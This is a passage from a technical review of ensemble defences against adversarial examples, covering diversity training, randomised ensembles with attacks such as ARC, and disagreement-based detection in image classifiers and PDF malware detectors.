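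Yang and colleagues then measured transfer between the members of each kind of ensemble, at a limit of 0.03. Attacks on one ADP member fooled a second member 60% to 70% of the time, and two of the three GAL members shared over 80% of their adversarial examples. With DVERGE, the rate was 3% to 6%. DVERGE also did best against attacks from outside surrogates, in a test that counted an image as correct only if the ensemble resisted all 30 altered versions of it. Yang and colleagues describe its robustness against attackers with full access as still quite low.

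*TRS* compared the methods under white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, including a version of TRS without the smoothness penalty. The robust accuracies were:

| Method | One-step FGSM, limit 0.02 | 50-step PGD, limit 0.01 | 50-step PGD, limit 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS, gradient penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
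| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The gradient penalty gives no protection against PGD when used without the smoothness penalty, as the curved example would suggest. An evaluation that used only FGSM would make it seem to work better that way.

Low transfer between DVERGE's members did not stop a joint attack, as was also true of the combined detectors that He, Wei and colleagues attacked. An attack on one DVERGE member almost never fooled another at a limit of 0.03, but an attack on all the members together left only 10.5% of images correctly classified at the smaller limit of 0.02.

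Even the figures for DVERGE and TRS are upper limits on their robustness. The same PGD test left ADP with 9.0% accuracy, close to the figure Tramèr and colleagues found before they repeated their attack and added a second one. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (Deng and Mu, 2023) later tested TRS with AutoAttack at the more common perturbation limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, and found a robust accuracy of only 9.1%.

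### Diversity training and adversarial training

Adversarial training makes each member less likely to fail, while diversity training is meant to make the members' failures less correlated. In principle, an ensemble could benefit from both.

Pang and colleagues reported that adding ADP to adversarial training raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.2% under ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.02. But this was the kind of short attack that had made ADP alone look robust, so the gain may disappear under a longer one. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences that included adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. One cause was training against a weak attack, which leaves a model vulnerable to stronger ones.

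Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison between five-member ensembles trained with DVERGE, with adversarial training, or with both. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training improved accuracy on clean images and under transfer attacks, but the combination did worse than adversarial training alone against white-box attacks with larger perturbations. They attribute this to the members' limited capacity, since learning diverse non-robust features leaves less room for robust ones.

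Ensemble adversarial training, an older method, is also meant to block transfer. It trains a model on adversarial examples made against other, already trained models, which stay fixed. Despite its name, the method can produce a single model. When Kariyappa and Qureshi applied it to their five-network ensemble, accuracy under the most successful transfer attack was 65.9%, compared with 50.0% for GAL. Combining the two methods raised it to 71.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 87.9% to 84.7%.

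Results from different papers are hard to compare because the same name can refer to an ensemble trained with or without adversarial examples. ADP had a robust accuracy of 0.1% at a limit of 0.02 in one of the tests above, but Deng and Mu reported 35.5% for it at the larger limit of 8/255. Their version classified only 82% of clean images correctly, compared with about 93% for Pang and colleagues' original. Adversarial training typically causes a loss of this size, and it probably accounts for most of the robustness of Deng and Mu's version.

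### A theory for two networks

Most later work studies what an ensemble can add to adversarial training. Deng and Mu prove that averaging two networks reduces errors on pairs of inputs that are close together but belong to different classes, such as a cat and a dog that look alike. Adversarial training makes such pairs harder to separate because it flattens the network's response to small changes in the input.

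The proof assumes that, with a probability of at least 42.5%, a network gets one picture in the pair right with high confidence and gives the other the same label with lower confidence. Averaging can then correct the less confident mistakes. If one member gives the dog picture 0.55 for "cat" and the other gives it 0.65 for "dog", the average is 0.55 for "dog".

The theorem covers two simple feed-forward networks with limited curvature, and it concerns the average error on a fixed set of difficult pairs. It does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst input near each picture. It also compares two networks with one network of the same kind, so the ensemble uses twice as much compute as the single network.

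Deng and Mu used the theory to design iGAT, a training method that they add to existing ensembles. It generates adversarial examples against the whole ensemble and gives most of them to members that already handle such examples relatively well. In an ensemble of eight, the member that gives an example's correct class the highest probability receives that example about half the time, and the second-best member receives it a quarter of the time. Giving the examples mainly to the weakest members resulted in 41.3% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 46.3% for iGAT.

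iGAT's gains varied. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it raised ADP's robust accuracy from 35.5% to 40.4%, but DVERGE's only from 39.2% to 39.5%. On CIFAR-100, it lowered one method's robust accuracy. The headline 17% improvement is relative and amounts to less than seven percentage points.

The aggregation rule sometimes mattered more than the training. GAL's robust accuracy was 36.8% when the ensemble averaged its members' probabilities, but 9.3% when it scored each class by the highest probability any member gave it. Under the second rule, a single confident member can decide the answer.

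AutoAttack is a strong general test, but nobody had adapted it to iGAT. The comparison covered only eight-member ensembles and had no single-network baseline with the same total compute.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, make each member concentrate on the images where its contribution is most likely to decide the answer. In an ensemble of three, these are the images on which the other two disagree. The method, collaborative ensemble adversarial training, adds a penalty when an attack changes member a's output:

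$$e^{\mu\lvert h_b(\tilde x) - h_c(\tilde x)\rvert}\;\big\lvert f_a(\tilde x) - f_a(x)\big\rvert^2$$

Here x̃ is the attacked image, f_a is member a's output, and h_b and h_c are the probabilities that the other two members give the correct class. When μ is 5, an image with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 counts about 55 times as much as one where they are equal. A similar term for clean images helps preserve ordinary accuracy. The penalty gives more weight to training images on which members disagree, but it does not reward members for being different.

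With this setting, the method had a robust accuracy of 51.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.031, and 85.7% accuracy on clean images. The best of six competing ensemble methods reached 47.7% robust accuracy. Another setting gave 89.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack. Li and colleagues also added the penalty to older methods, raising robust accuracy from 36.1% to 43.0% for ADP and from 34.7% to 44.2% for GAL.

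The attacks were again standard ones, and the main comparison was with other ensembles. A baseline with equal compute also matters, because larger networks usually gain more from adversarial training. In earlier tests by Devvrit and colleagues, a single defended network had a robust accuracy of 54.86% at nearly the same limit. The architectures and attacks differed, so a direct comparison is unreliable, but the result still shows that outscoring other ensembles is not enough to justify using one.

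*E-SMAD* (Naseem, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposed an ensemble of student networks, each trained to imitate a different version of a teacher network's output probabilities. To create these versions, the method divides the teacher's logit for each class by a number called a temperature before applying softmax. The correct class always has the lowest temperature, and each student has a different random assignment of temperatures to the wrong classes.

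Suppose the teacher's logits for a picture of a horse are 3 for "deer" and 1 for "airplane". Dividing them by temperatures of 2 and 4 gives 1.5 and 0.25, so the first student learns that "deer" is about 3.5 times as likely as "airplane". If the temperatures are swapped for the second student, it learns a ratio of only 1.3. The ensemble averages the students' logits. The students can train separately, so this method needs less memory at any one time than ADP and GAL.

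Naseem and colleagues tested the ensemble on three image datasets with FGSM, iterated FGSM, PGD and an attack that searches for small changes that fool the model. The attacks succeeded less often, and accuracy on clean images stayed high in most cases. They call the method competitive with ADP and GAL, among others, but those two did poorly in white-box tests, so matching them is weak evidence of robustness.

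The four attacks are general and were not designed for this defence. Earlier defences based on imitating a teacher produced very large differences between logits, which made the usual attack loss hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues note that dividing the logits by a large constant was enough to break these defences, so an adaptive test of the student ensemble should at least try this. A fair single-model baseline would use as much compute as the teacher and all the students combined.

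## Choosing a member at random

An attacker who knows an ensemble's aggregation rule can optimise an input against the joint decision. A randomised ensemble has no joint decision to attack. The system draws one member for each input, and that member answers alone. The attacker may know all the members and their probabilities, but has to fix the input before the draw and cannot influence it. On an altered input x′ with correct label y, the expected accuracy is

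$$A(x') = \sum_m \alpha_m\,\mathbf{1}\{c_m(x') = y\}$$

Here α_m is the probability of drawing member m, c_m(x′) is the label it gives, and the indicator **1** equals 1 if that label is right and 0 if wrong. The attacker looks for the allowed change that minimizes A.

Suppose an ensemble has five members, each equally likely to be chosen. An attack that fools three of them defeats a majority vote every time, but a randomised ensemble only 60% of the time. An attack that fools two doesn't change the result of the vote, but makes the randomised ensemble wrong 40% of the time. Random choice also takes less compute than voting, because the system runs only one member per input. But with a single answer there are no votes to compare, so the system cannot set a quorum or monitor disagreement.

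A system with good expected accuracy can still be seriously vulnerable to an attacker who can try again. Five submissions of the image that fools two of the five members have a 92% chance of producing at least one error. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier research on such attackers, but its own analysis is of the long-run average. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to remove the randomness from classifiers that add noise to their input, by making several random draws in advance, keeping them fixed, and taking a majority vote over the results. Repeating an input then doesn't help the attacker, but the system has to run the classifier once per draw.

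### The game-theoretic argument

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses a perturbation for every possible input. The analysis covers two classes and assumes that the attacker does not randomise and incurs a penalty, either for each input changed or for the size of the changes. The penalty represents the computation needed or the risk of detection.

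Because of the penalty, the attacker changes only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it. Suppose the classes are cats and dogs, and the penalty grows with the number of images changed. The attacker then moves every cat near the boundary to the dog side. Any picture left in the strip just inside the cat side is probably a dog, so the defender's best response is to relabel the strip "dog". But this moves the boundary, and the old attack is no longer the best one. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

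Pinot and colleagues then prove that a random mixture can improve on any fixed classifier. The defender finds the best attack on the original classifier, then adds the classifier that performs best against that attack. If the system draws the original often enough and the added classifier otherwise, the worst-case risk, after subtracting the attacker's penalty, is strictly lower than for the original alone. The theorem does not give the size of the reduction.

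A small example in the paper shows the trade-off. An attacker can fool the original classifier on eight points. Adversarial training blocks five of these attacks but makes four new ones possible, leaving seven. Choosing at random, with equal probability, between the original and a second classifier leaves two of the old attacks fully effective, makes the other six work half the time, and adds three new ones that also work half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

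The theorem led to a defence called Boosted Adversarial Training, or BAT. It trains one network adversarially, then trains a second in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first. The system used the first network 80% of the time. Under PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.031, the pair was 55% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%.

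In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both the attacker and the defender randomise, and proved that approximate equilibria then always exist. Finding one is harder. According to *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023), some general algorithms that would suit this game must store every strategy either side has tried, which is impractical except on small datasets.

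### How the standard test goes wrong

The test of BAT already accounted for the randomness. With only two members, Pinot and colleagues could average over the draw exactly, without sampling. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this kind of averaging is the problem.

Suppose each member is a linear classifier with weights w_m, and y is +1 or −1. The gradient of the expected loss is

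$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[L] = -y\sum_m \alpha_m\lambda_m w_m$$

where λ_m lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how confident member m is. A single linear classifier with weights Σα_mλ_mw_m would give PGD the same direction. Each step therefore attacks this auxiliary classifier, which the ensemble may not contain.

As an example, a system could choose with equal probability between the two linear members from the discussion of orthogonal gradients, which have margins A = 1 − 1.2u and B = 1 − 1.2v. The change (u, v) can have an L2 norm of at most 1.

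| Change (u, v) | A | B | Expected loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 100% |
| (1, 0) | −0.20 | 1 | 0.56 | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −0.20 | 0.56 | 50% |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 100% |

Fooling either member halves the accuracy. PGD on the expected loss follows the diagonal between the directions that fool each member and fools neither, so the measured robustness would be perfect. A better optimiser would not help, because the diagonal has the highest expected loss.

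Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same effect in neural networks. One BAT ensemble had an accuracy of 61.10% under PGD, 62.80% when the attack used a random start, and 62.95% with ten restarts. More search should lower the measured accuracy, so a rise suggests that the attack has the wrong objective. The members' gradients can also cancel out, which stops the attack early. Methods that push gradients apart, such as GAL and TRS, can therefore make a randomised ensemble look more robust than it is.

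### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), deals with the members one at a time and checks the expected accuracy directly. For linear members it works as follows:

1. Order the members by probability, highest first, and start with no change.
2. Find the direction that fools the next member with the smallest change.
3. Add enough of this direction to the current change to fool that member, if it is within reach, and rescale the result to the perturbation limit.
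4. Compute the ensemble's expected accuracy. Keep the new change if the accuracy is no higher than before, and otherwise return to the previous one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every member has had a turn.

In the example, ARC starts with (1, 0), which fools A. The next step, meant to fool B as well, gives roughly (0.19, 0.98), which fools B but no longer fools A. The expected accuracy stays at 50%, the lowest possible here. For neural networks, ARC repeats the procedure many times in small steps, treating each network as linear near the current image.

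The table shows the robust accuracy of BAT ensembles on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255. Each ensemble pairs the single network from the second column with one other network.

| Architecture | Single network, PGD | Ensemble, PGD on expected loss | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| VGG-16 | 49.02% | 57.82% | 42.93% |
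| ResNet-18 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |

For ResNet-20, an apparent gain of 15 percentage points became a loss of five. A simple check would have exposed the error. These ensembles used the robust network about 90% of the time. Even if the other network were always right, an attacker who ran PGD on the robust one alone would leave an expected accuracy of at most 0.9 × 45.66% + 10%, or about 51%, so the reported 61% had to be too high.

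The single networks were attacked with PGD rather than ARC, which may account for part of the loss. But when Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and used ARC throughout, the BAT ensemble was always most accurate when it used only the adversarially trained network, with no randomisation.

They also built a randomised ensemble from three DVERGE networks. Each network still classified about 87% of images correctly when the attack targeted one of the others. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 43.36% under PGD on the expected loss and 14.88% under ARC. An accuracy of 14.88% means that, on average, about two and a half of the three networks misclassify each image, so a joint attack again succeeded even though attacks on one network rarely transferred to the others.

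ARC is guaranteed to find a harmful change whenever one exists if all the members are two-class linear classifiers and classify the input correctly, but it may not find the most harmful one. Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2023) prove in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* that finding the most harmful change is NP-hard even for linear members. They aim for an intermediate goal, a change that fools a group of members when no change available to the attacker could fool that whole group and another member as well.

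*Lattice Climber Attack* (2025), a machine-learning conference paper, presents an attack that builds up a group of fooled members one at a time. In one example, the attack fools member 3, fails to add member 2, adds member 4, and fails to add member 1, so it ends with members 3 and 4 fooled. A different order could have led to members 1 and 4 instead. The final group therefore depends on the order in which the attack tries the members, and it may not be the group with the highest total probability. The guarantee of reaching a complete group again applies to two-class linear members.

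### When random choice still helps

Randomising helps if an attacker can fool several members separately but has to choose between them. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* measures this with the "matching penny gap", after a coin game in which a predictable player loses. For one input, the gap is the total probability of the members that the attacker could fool individually, minus the highest total probability that a single change can fool. If the attacker can fool four of five equally likely members one at a time, but only two with the same change, the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Averaged over all inputs,

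$$\text{risk of the ensemble} = \text{average risk of its members} - \text{average gap}$$

where risk is the error rate under the best possible attack. To beat its best member, the ensemble needs an average gap larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the best member's risk. If the members have parallel decision boundaries, the gap is zero and randomising cannot help. At the other extreme, imagine one input surrounded by infinitely many linear classifiers, each of which the attacker can fool with exactly one change, a different one for each classifier. Every classifier has a risk of 100%, but a uniform random choice among them has a risk of zero.

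For two members with risks η₁ and η₂, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, derive an exact condition. Let P be the share of inputs on which the attacker can fool either member but not both at once. Randomising helps only if

$$P > \lvert \eta_1 - \eta_2 \rvert$$

and the best policy is then to draw each member half the time. If both members have a risk of 50% and P is 20%, the ensemble's risk is 40%. If the second member's risk is 80%, the defender should use only the first. This explains the failure of BAT, whose second network has almost no robustness of its own. Transferability also keeps P small in practice.

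The same paper introduces BARRE, a training method that avoids a weak second member. Each new network starts as a copy of the previous one and trains on attacks against the whole randomised ensemble, itself included. Under ARC at a limit of 8/255, the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Architecture | Members | Single network | Random choice, independent adversarial training | Random choice, BARRE |
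|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% |

Most of the gain came without any special effort to make the members diverse, from independently trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The gains are far below the theoretical limit of 88% for five networks as robust as the single ResNet-20. ARC does not always find the most harmful change, so a stronger attack might reduce the gains further.

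The clearest advantage of choosing a member at random is that it takes less computation. Four ResNet-18 networks trained with a method called MRBoost, with their outputs combined in the usual way, had a robust accuracy of 52.15% but needed 4.4 billion operations per image. BARRE reached nearly the same accuracy with 1.1 billion, although it still has to store all four networks.

### Whether a fixed rule could do as well

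A random choice between classifiers can be more robust than each of its members without being more robust than every fixed classifier. In one small example, every straight-line classifier has a risk of at least one third, but a random choice between two of them has a risk of one quarter. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues prove that with two classes, there is always a fixed classifier at least as robust as a given randomised one.

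Suppose a randomised ensemble chooses with equal probability between two members that each output yes or no. Compare it with two fixed rules, "yes if either member outputs yes" and "yes only if both do". The average of the rules' risks equals the ensemble's risk, so at least one rule does as well as the ensemble or better. This does not contradict the result of Pinot and colleagues, which assumes a penalty on the attacker. A fixed rule takes more computation than the randomised ensemble because it needs both members' outputs.

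With more than two classes, random choice can beat every fixed classifier. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, give an example with five inputs from five different classes, arranged in a ring. For each pair of neighbours, there is a point to which the attacker can move either input. A fixed classifier can give only one label at each such point, which leaves the other input exposed, so it can protect at most two of the five inputs and its risk is at least 60%. A classifier that gives each of the two labels half the time has a risk of 50%.

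The difference can be much larger. If an attacker can move any two inputs to a shared point, but no three, a fixed classifier can protect only one input. With ten classes, its risk is 90%, compared with 50% for random choice. These examples use artificial sets of points and compare the best possible classifiers. They don't show whether real images have this structure or whether training could exploit it.

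### Giving each user a different model

Abdelnabi and Fritz propose choosing a model at random once per deployment instead of once per input. Each device receives one model from a set, so an attacker who obtains a device can study only that model. The operator can also hold some models back and release them when attackers find a way to fool one already in use. Each model is deterministic, so ordinary PGD works on it and resubmitting an input gives the same answer.

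The defence relies on attacks transferring poorly between the models. For each pair, training penalises any increase in model i's loss when the input moves along model j's gradient:

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\max\big(L_i(x+\varepsilon_1\nabla_x L_j,\,y)-L_i(x,y),\;0\big)$$

If n models are equally common, and an attack always fools the model it was made for and fools each of the others with probability t, its success rate across all devices is 1/n + (1 − 1/n)t. With eight models and t = 10%, this is 21%, compared with 100% if every device ran the same model.

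Abdelnabi and Fritz trained sets of three to eight networks on CIFAR-10. Attacks transferred between them much less than between networks trained with ADP. Average robust accuracy, which includes attacks on models the attacker has never seen, was higher than for a set of adversarially trained networks, and accuracy on clean images did not fall. An attack can still succeed on the model the attacker holds, so the defence limits how far an attack spreads but does not protect the device the attack was designed for.

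An attacker who acquires several devices may collect several models and optimise against all of them. Abdelnabi and Fritz include this "oracle" attacker in their threat model. As with DVERGE, low transfer between pairs of models may not stop such an attack, so the protection depends on how many models the attacker has not obtained.

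## Disagreement as a warning sign, and attacks that suppress it

An ensemble that runs all its members on every input can compare their answers, which a randomised ensemble cannot do. Several defences use this comparison as an alarm. If the members disagree too much, the system abstains and treats the input as a possible attack. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. An attacked input splits the members.
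2. An ordinary input does not.
3. An attacker cannot restore agreement and still get what the attack was for.
4. Disagreement therefore identifies attacks.

Raising an alarm when an ensemble's members disagree is easier than getting a correct vote from them, because the alarm works even if every member is wrong, as long as they choose different labels.

### Measuring disagreement on one input

The simplest signal is the vote share, the fraction of members that choose the leading class. It ignores how confident the members are. The predictive variance takes confidence into account by measuring how far the members' probabilities spread around their average. Another signal uses entropy, which for a set of class probabilities p is

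$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Entropy is 0 bits if one class has all the probability, and 1 bit if two classes have half each. If p_m stands for member m's probabilities and p̄ for the average over M members, their disagreement is

$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the members' individual predictions. Subtracting the second from the first leaves D, the uncertainty that comes from differences between the members. Researchers call D the mutual information, and it equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used to measure disagreement in deep ensembles.

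The table compares three invented ensembles of five members that choose between "horse" and "airplane":

| Members' probabilities for "horse" | Vote share | Variance | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident agreement: all 0.98 | 100% | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Doubtful agreement: all 0.6 | 100% | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Split: 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.15, 0.15 | 60% | 0.135 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

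The doubtful ensemble and the split one have the same average, so an alarm based on the entropy of the mean can't distinguish them, but variance and D can. The difference matters because members can share a doubt for good reason, such as whether a scrawl is a "5" or an "S". Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, studied why mutual information seems to work well for detecting attacks. They also found weaknesses in Monte Carlo dropout, which gets several predictions from one network by randomly switching off parts of it, and proposed ensembles to improve the estimates. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) stresses that the method that produces the predictions and the measure that summarises them are separate choices. An attack can defeat one measure but not another.

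None of these signals compares an input with the training data. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies models that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that closely correlated members produce a low uncertainty estimate even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already seen a harmless case when they showed letters to networks trained on digits. The networks disagreed about letters that look nothing like a digit but agreed about the letter "I", which resembles a 1.

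### Mutual agreement in malware detection

Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, built a disagreement alarm for malware detectors and called the method mutual agreement analysis. Their main test was on PDFrate, which looks for malicious PDF documents. PDFrate computes 202 features of a file's structure and metadata, such as the number of JavaScript objects, and feeds them to a random forest, here an ensemble of 1,000 decision trees. Each tree learns from a random part of the training data and chooses among random selections of features. If v is the share of trees that vote "malicious", the mutual agreement is

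$$A = 2\,\lvert v - 0.5\rvert$$

A is 1 if all the trees agree and 0 if they split evenly. Smutz and Stavrou usually set the threshold at 0.5, so PDFrate answered "uncertain" when between 25% and 75% of the trees voted "malicious". A verdict therefore required three quarters of the trees to agree, instead of half.

The researchers expected attacks to make the trees disagree, because an unfamiliar file forces each tree to extrapolate, and trees that learned from different data and features extrapolate differently. As expected, almost every tree they examined was better than average on some attacks and worse on others.

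On 100,000 documents from a real network, a PDFrate classifier trained on a public collection called Contagio rated 1.6% of the benign documents and 19 of the 273 malicious ones as uncertain. It rated none of the malicious documents as benign. Because malicious documents were so rare, it rated about 85 benign documents as uncertain for each malicious one. Disagreement mostly picked out unfamiliar files, which made it useful for choosing training data. In a separate set of 10,000 files, 200 were rated uncertain or malicious, and adding only those to the training data improved results on benign documents about as much as adding all 10,000.

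Smutz and Stavrou then turned to published attacks. In a mimicry attack, the attacker adds decoy elements to a malicious PDF, which PDF readers ignore but PDFrate counts. The table shows how many of 100 such files passed as benign:

| What the attacker knew | Passed under a majority vote | Passed with the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The features | 72 | 2 |
| The features and the type of classifier | 85 | 7 |
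| The features and the training data | 74 | 10 |
| All three | 95 | 33 |

The alarm stopped most of the files, but a third of them got through when the attacker knew everything about the classifier. To win a majority vote, the attacker has to bring the share of "malicious" votes below 50%. Below 25%, the trees agree again and the alarm does not go off. With only two classes, the attacker can therefore restore agreement by taking the original attack further. These attackers had not planned for the alarm, but they had tested their files on a copy of PDFrate and kept the best-scoring version of each, which also lowered the share of "malicious" votes.

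In a reverse mimicry attack, the attacker starts with a benign PDF and hides malicious content inside it. The Contagio classifier labelled two thirds of 300 such files benign. The most successful method, which got 93 of 100 files through, put a malicious document in a compressed part of the file that PDFrate did not unpack. All the trees received the features of a harmless document, so nothing in their input would cause them to disagree. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden document and submitted it alone, 97.6% of the trees voted "malicious".

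A stricter threshold can stop more attacks. With a second classifier, trained on other data, 7 of 100 mimicry files passed at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.8, but the share of benign documents marked uncertain rose from 0.46% to 1.27%. Requiring all the trees to agree would have marked 46.4% of benign documents as uncertain.

### The role of feature bagging

To find out what makes members split on attacked files, Smutz and Stavrou built ensembles of 100 support vector machines, classifiers that each separate two classes with a single boundary. They varied how much of the training data and how many of the features each one received. The test files came from two versions of a gradient attack that had reliably fooled a single support vector machine. Each row gives results out of 100 files, and "flagged" means marked as malicious or uncertain:

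| Features per member | Ordinary malicious files flagged | Benign files accepted | Attack files flagged (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 2 | 100 and 99 |
| 7.5% | 99 | 41 | 100 and 100 |
| 10% | 98 | 93 | 99 and 92 |
| 12.5% | 98 | 94 | 5 and 1 |

When each member trained on a random part of the data but used all the features, the ensemble flagged none of the attack files, whatever the size of the sample. Smutz and Stavrou explain that a file can evade a classifier that uses all the features by imitating benign files in some of them. If each member uses only 10% of the features, or about 20, the file has to look benign in nearly all respects.

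The protection almost vanished between 10% and 12.5%, although results on ordinary files barely changed. A defender without attack files to test on could not have told the two settings apart. Smutz and Stavrou argue that this type of attack is infeasible against such an ensemble because the ensemble has no single predictable boundary. But the attacker had optimised the files against one support vector machine, so the test measures only how well the attack transfers.

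The method also helped detect new malware. Smutz and Stavrou withheld one family of Android malware at a time from training. A random forest with the alarm flagged an average of 83% of each unseen family, compared with 51% for the original detector. The people who wrote this malware had no particular reason to evade the alarm, so the test was much easier than an adaptive attack.

### Training members to disagree

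Feature bagging leaves it to chance whether members react differently to strange inputs. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, trained for this directly. Their loss for an ensemble of N members is

$$J = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \ln p_n^{\,y}(x) \;+\; \lambda \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{n<m} p_n(\tilde x)\cdot p_m(\tilde x)$$

The first term rewards each member for giving the correct class y a high probability on the clean image x. The second term penalises pairs of members that put their probability on the same class, even the correct one, when given x̃, a copy of the image with random noise. This penalty is meant to teach members to react differently to images outside the training distribution.

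To detect attacks, the system has each member rank the classes, with 0 for the most likely class, 1 for the next, and so on. It then adds up the ranks for each class and takes the lowest total as the disagreement. If all five members put "horse" first, the disagreement is 0. If three put "horse" first and two put it fourth, "horse" has a total of 6. If no other class has a lower total, the disagreement is 6, which is above the limit of 5 used for CIFAR-10, so the system rejects the image.

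On CIFAR-10, the ensemble rejected 4.6% of clean images and 39.2% of images with harmless random noise. It detected 68.1% of the examples from a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner that ignored the alarm. Bagnall and colleagues then used an iterated FGSM attack that aimed for a wrong label and for agreement at the same time. The last column of the table follows from their figures for detection and for accuracy on the images that the system accepted:

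| Weight on agreement in the attack | Images detected | Images accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 50% |
| 0.27 | 27.1% | 49% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 37% |

Aiming for agreement, at a weight of 0.27, nearly halved the detection rate but let no more wrong answers through, because more of the attacked images kept their correct label. In this test, the attacker had to choose between fooling the members and keeping them in agreement. But the attack was basic and used the same weight for every image, whereas a real attacker could try several weights on each image and keep whichever worked. Larger changes to the images removed the conflict. In one test, a high-strength Carlini and Wagner attack made no use of the alarm, yet the system classified only 9.6% of the images correctly and detected 7.0%, though Bagnall and colleagues considered the distortion very high.

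### Ensembles of specialists

Attacks on pictures of a given class tend to produce only a few wrong labels. Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples Through an Ensemble of Specialists*, proposed training each network on only some of the classes and rejecting inputs on which these specialists disagree. To choose each specialist's classes, Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, recorded which wrong labels FGSM produced for each class. They then divided all the classes into two groups, one containing the frequent wrong labels and the other containing the rest, including the class itself. With two groups per class, ten classes give up to 20 groups. The ensemble has one specialist for each group and a generalist trained on all ten classes.

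Each class belongs to one group in every pair, so ten specialists and the generalist can vote for it. If all eleven do, the system averages only their probabilities, which gives a confident answer. Otherwise, it averages the probabilities of all 21 members. No class can then have more than ten votes, which keeps the highest confidence at about one half. The system rejects anything at or below 0.5, so in practice it accepts a class only when all eleven members that can vote for it do so.

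Suppose attacks often make classifiers label airplanes as birds. One of the specialists trained on airplanes has then never learned the label "bird", so no attack can make it give that answer. Abbasi and colleagues therefore conclude that the specialists on airplanes cannot all move to "bird" together. This offers less protection than it seems to, because a wrong answer of "bird" requires votes only from the members trained on birds.

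The specialists accepted a wrong label on 25.7% of CIFAR-10 images that FGSM had altered to fool a separate network, compared with 36.6% for an ordinary ensemble of five. On clean images, they accepted a wrong label or needlessly rejected the image 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.5% for the ordinary ensemble and 12.1% for a single network. When the attacker had full access, ten steps of iterated FGSM succeeded on 34.2% of images against the specialists and 45.8% against the ordinary ensemble, though longer attacks might succeed more often. In a test on digits, 26 of 100 examples crafted on a different specialist ensemble also went undetected, some of them with obvious distortions. He, Wei and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that attacking all the relevant members could make them agree on a wrong label.

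### When an ordinary attack lowers uncertainty

All these alarms rely on the assumption that an attack creates disagreement unless the attacker takes care to avoid it. Some experiments support this. In *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), FGSM and PGD changed a classifier's answers but also raised its uncertainty well above the 0.222 measured on a clean image. PGD had the stronger effect. The evidence is a few example images.

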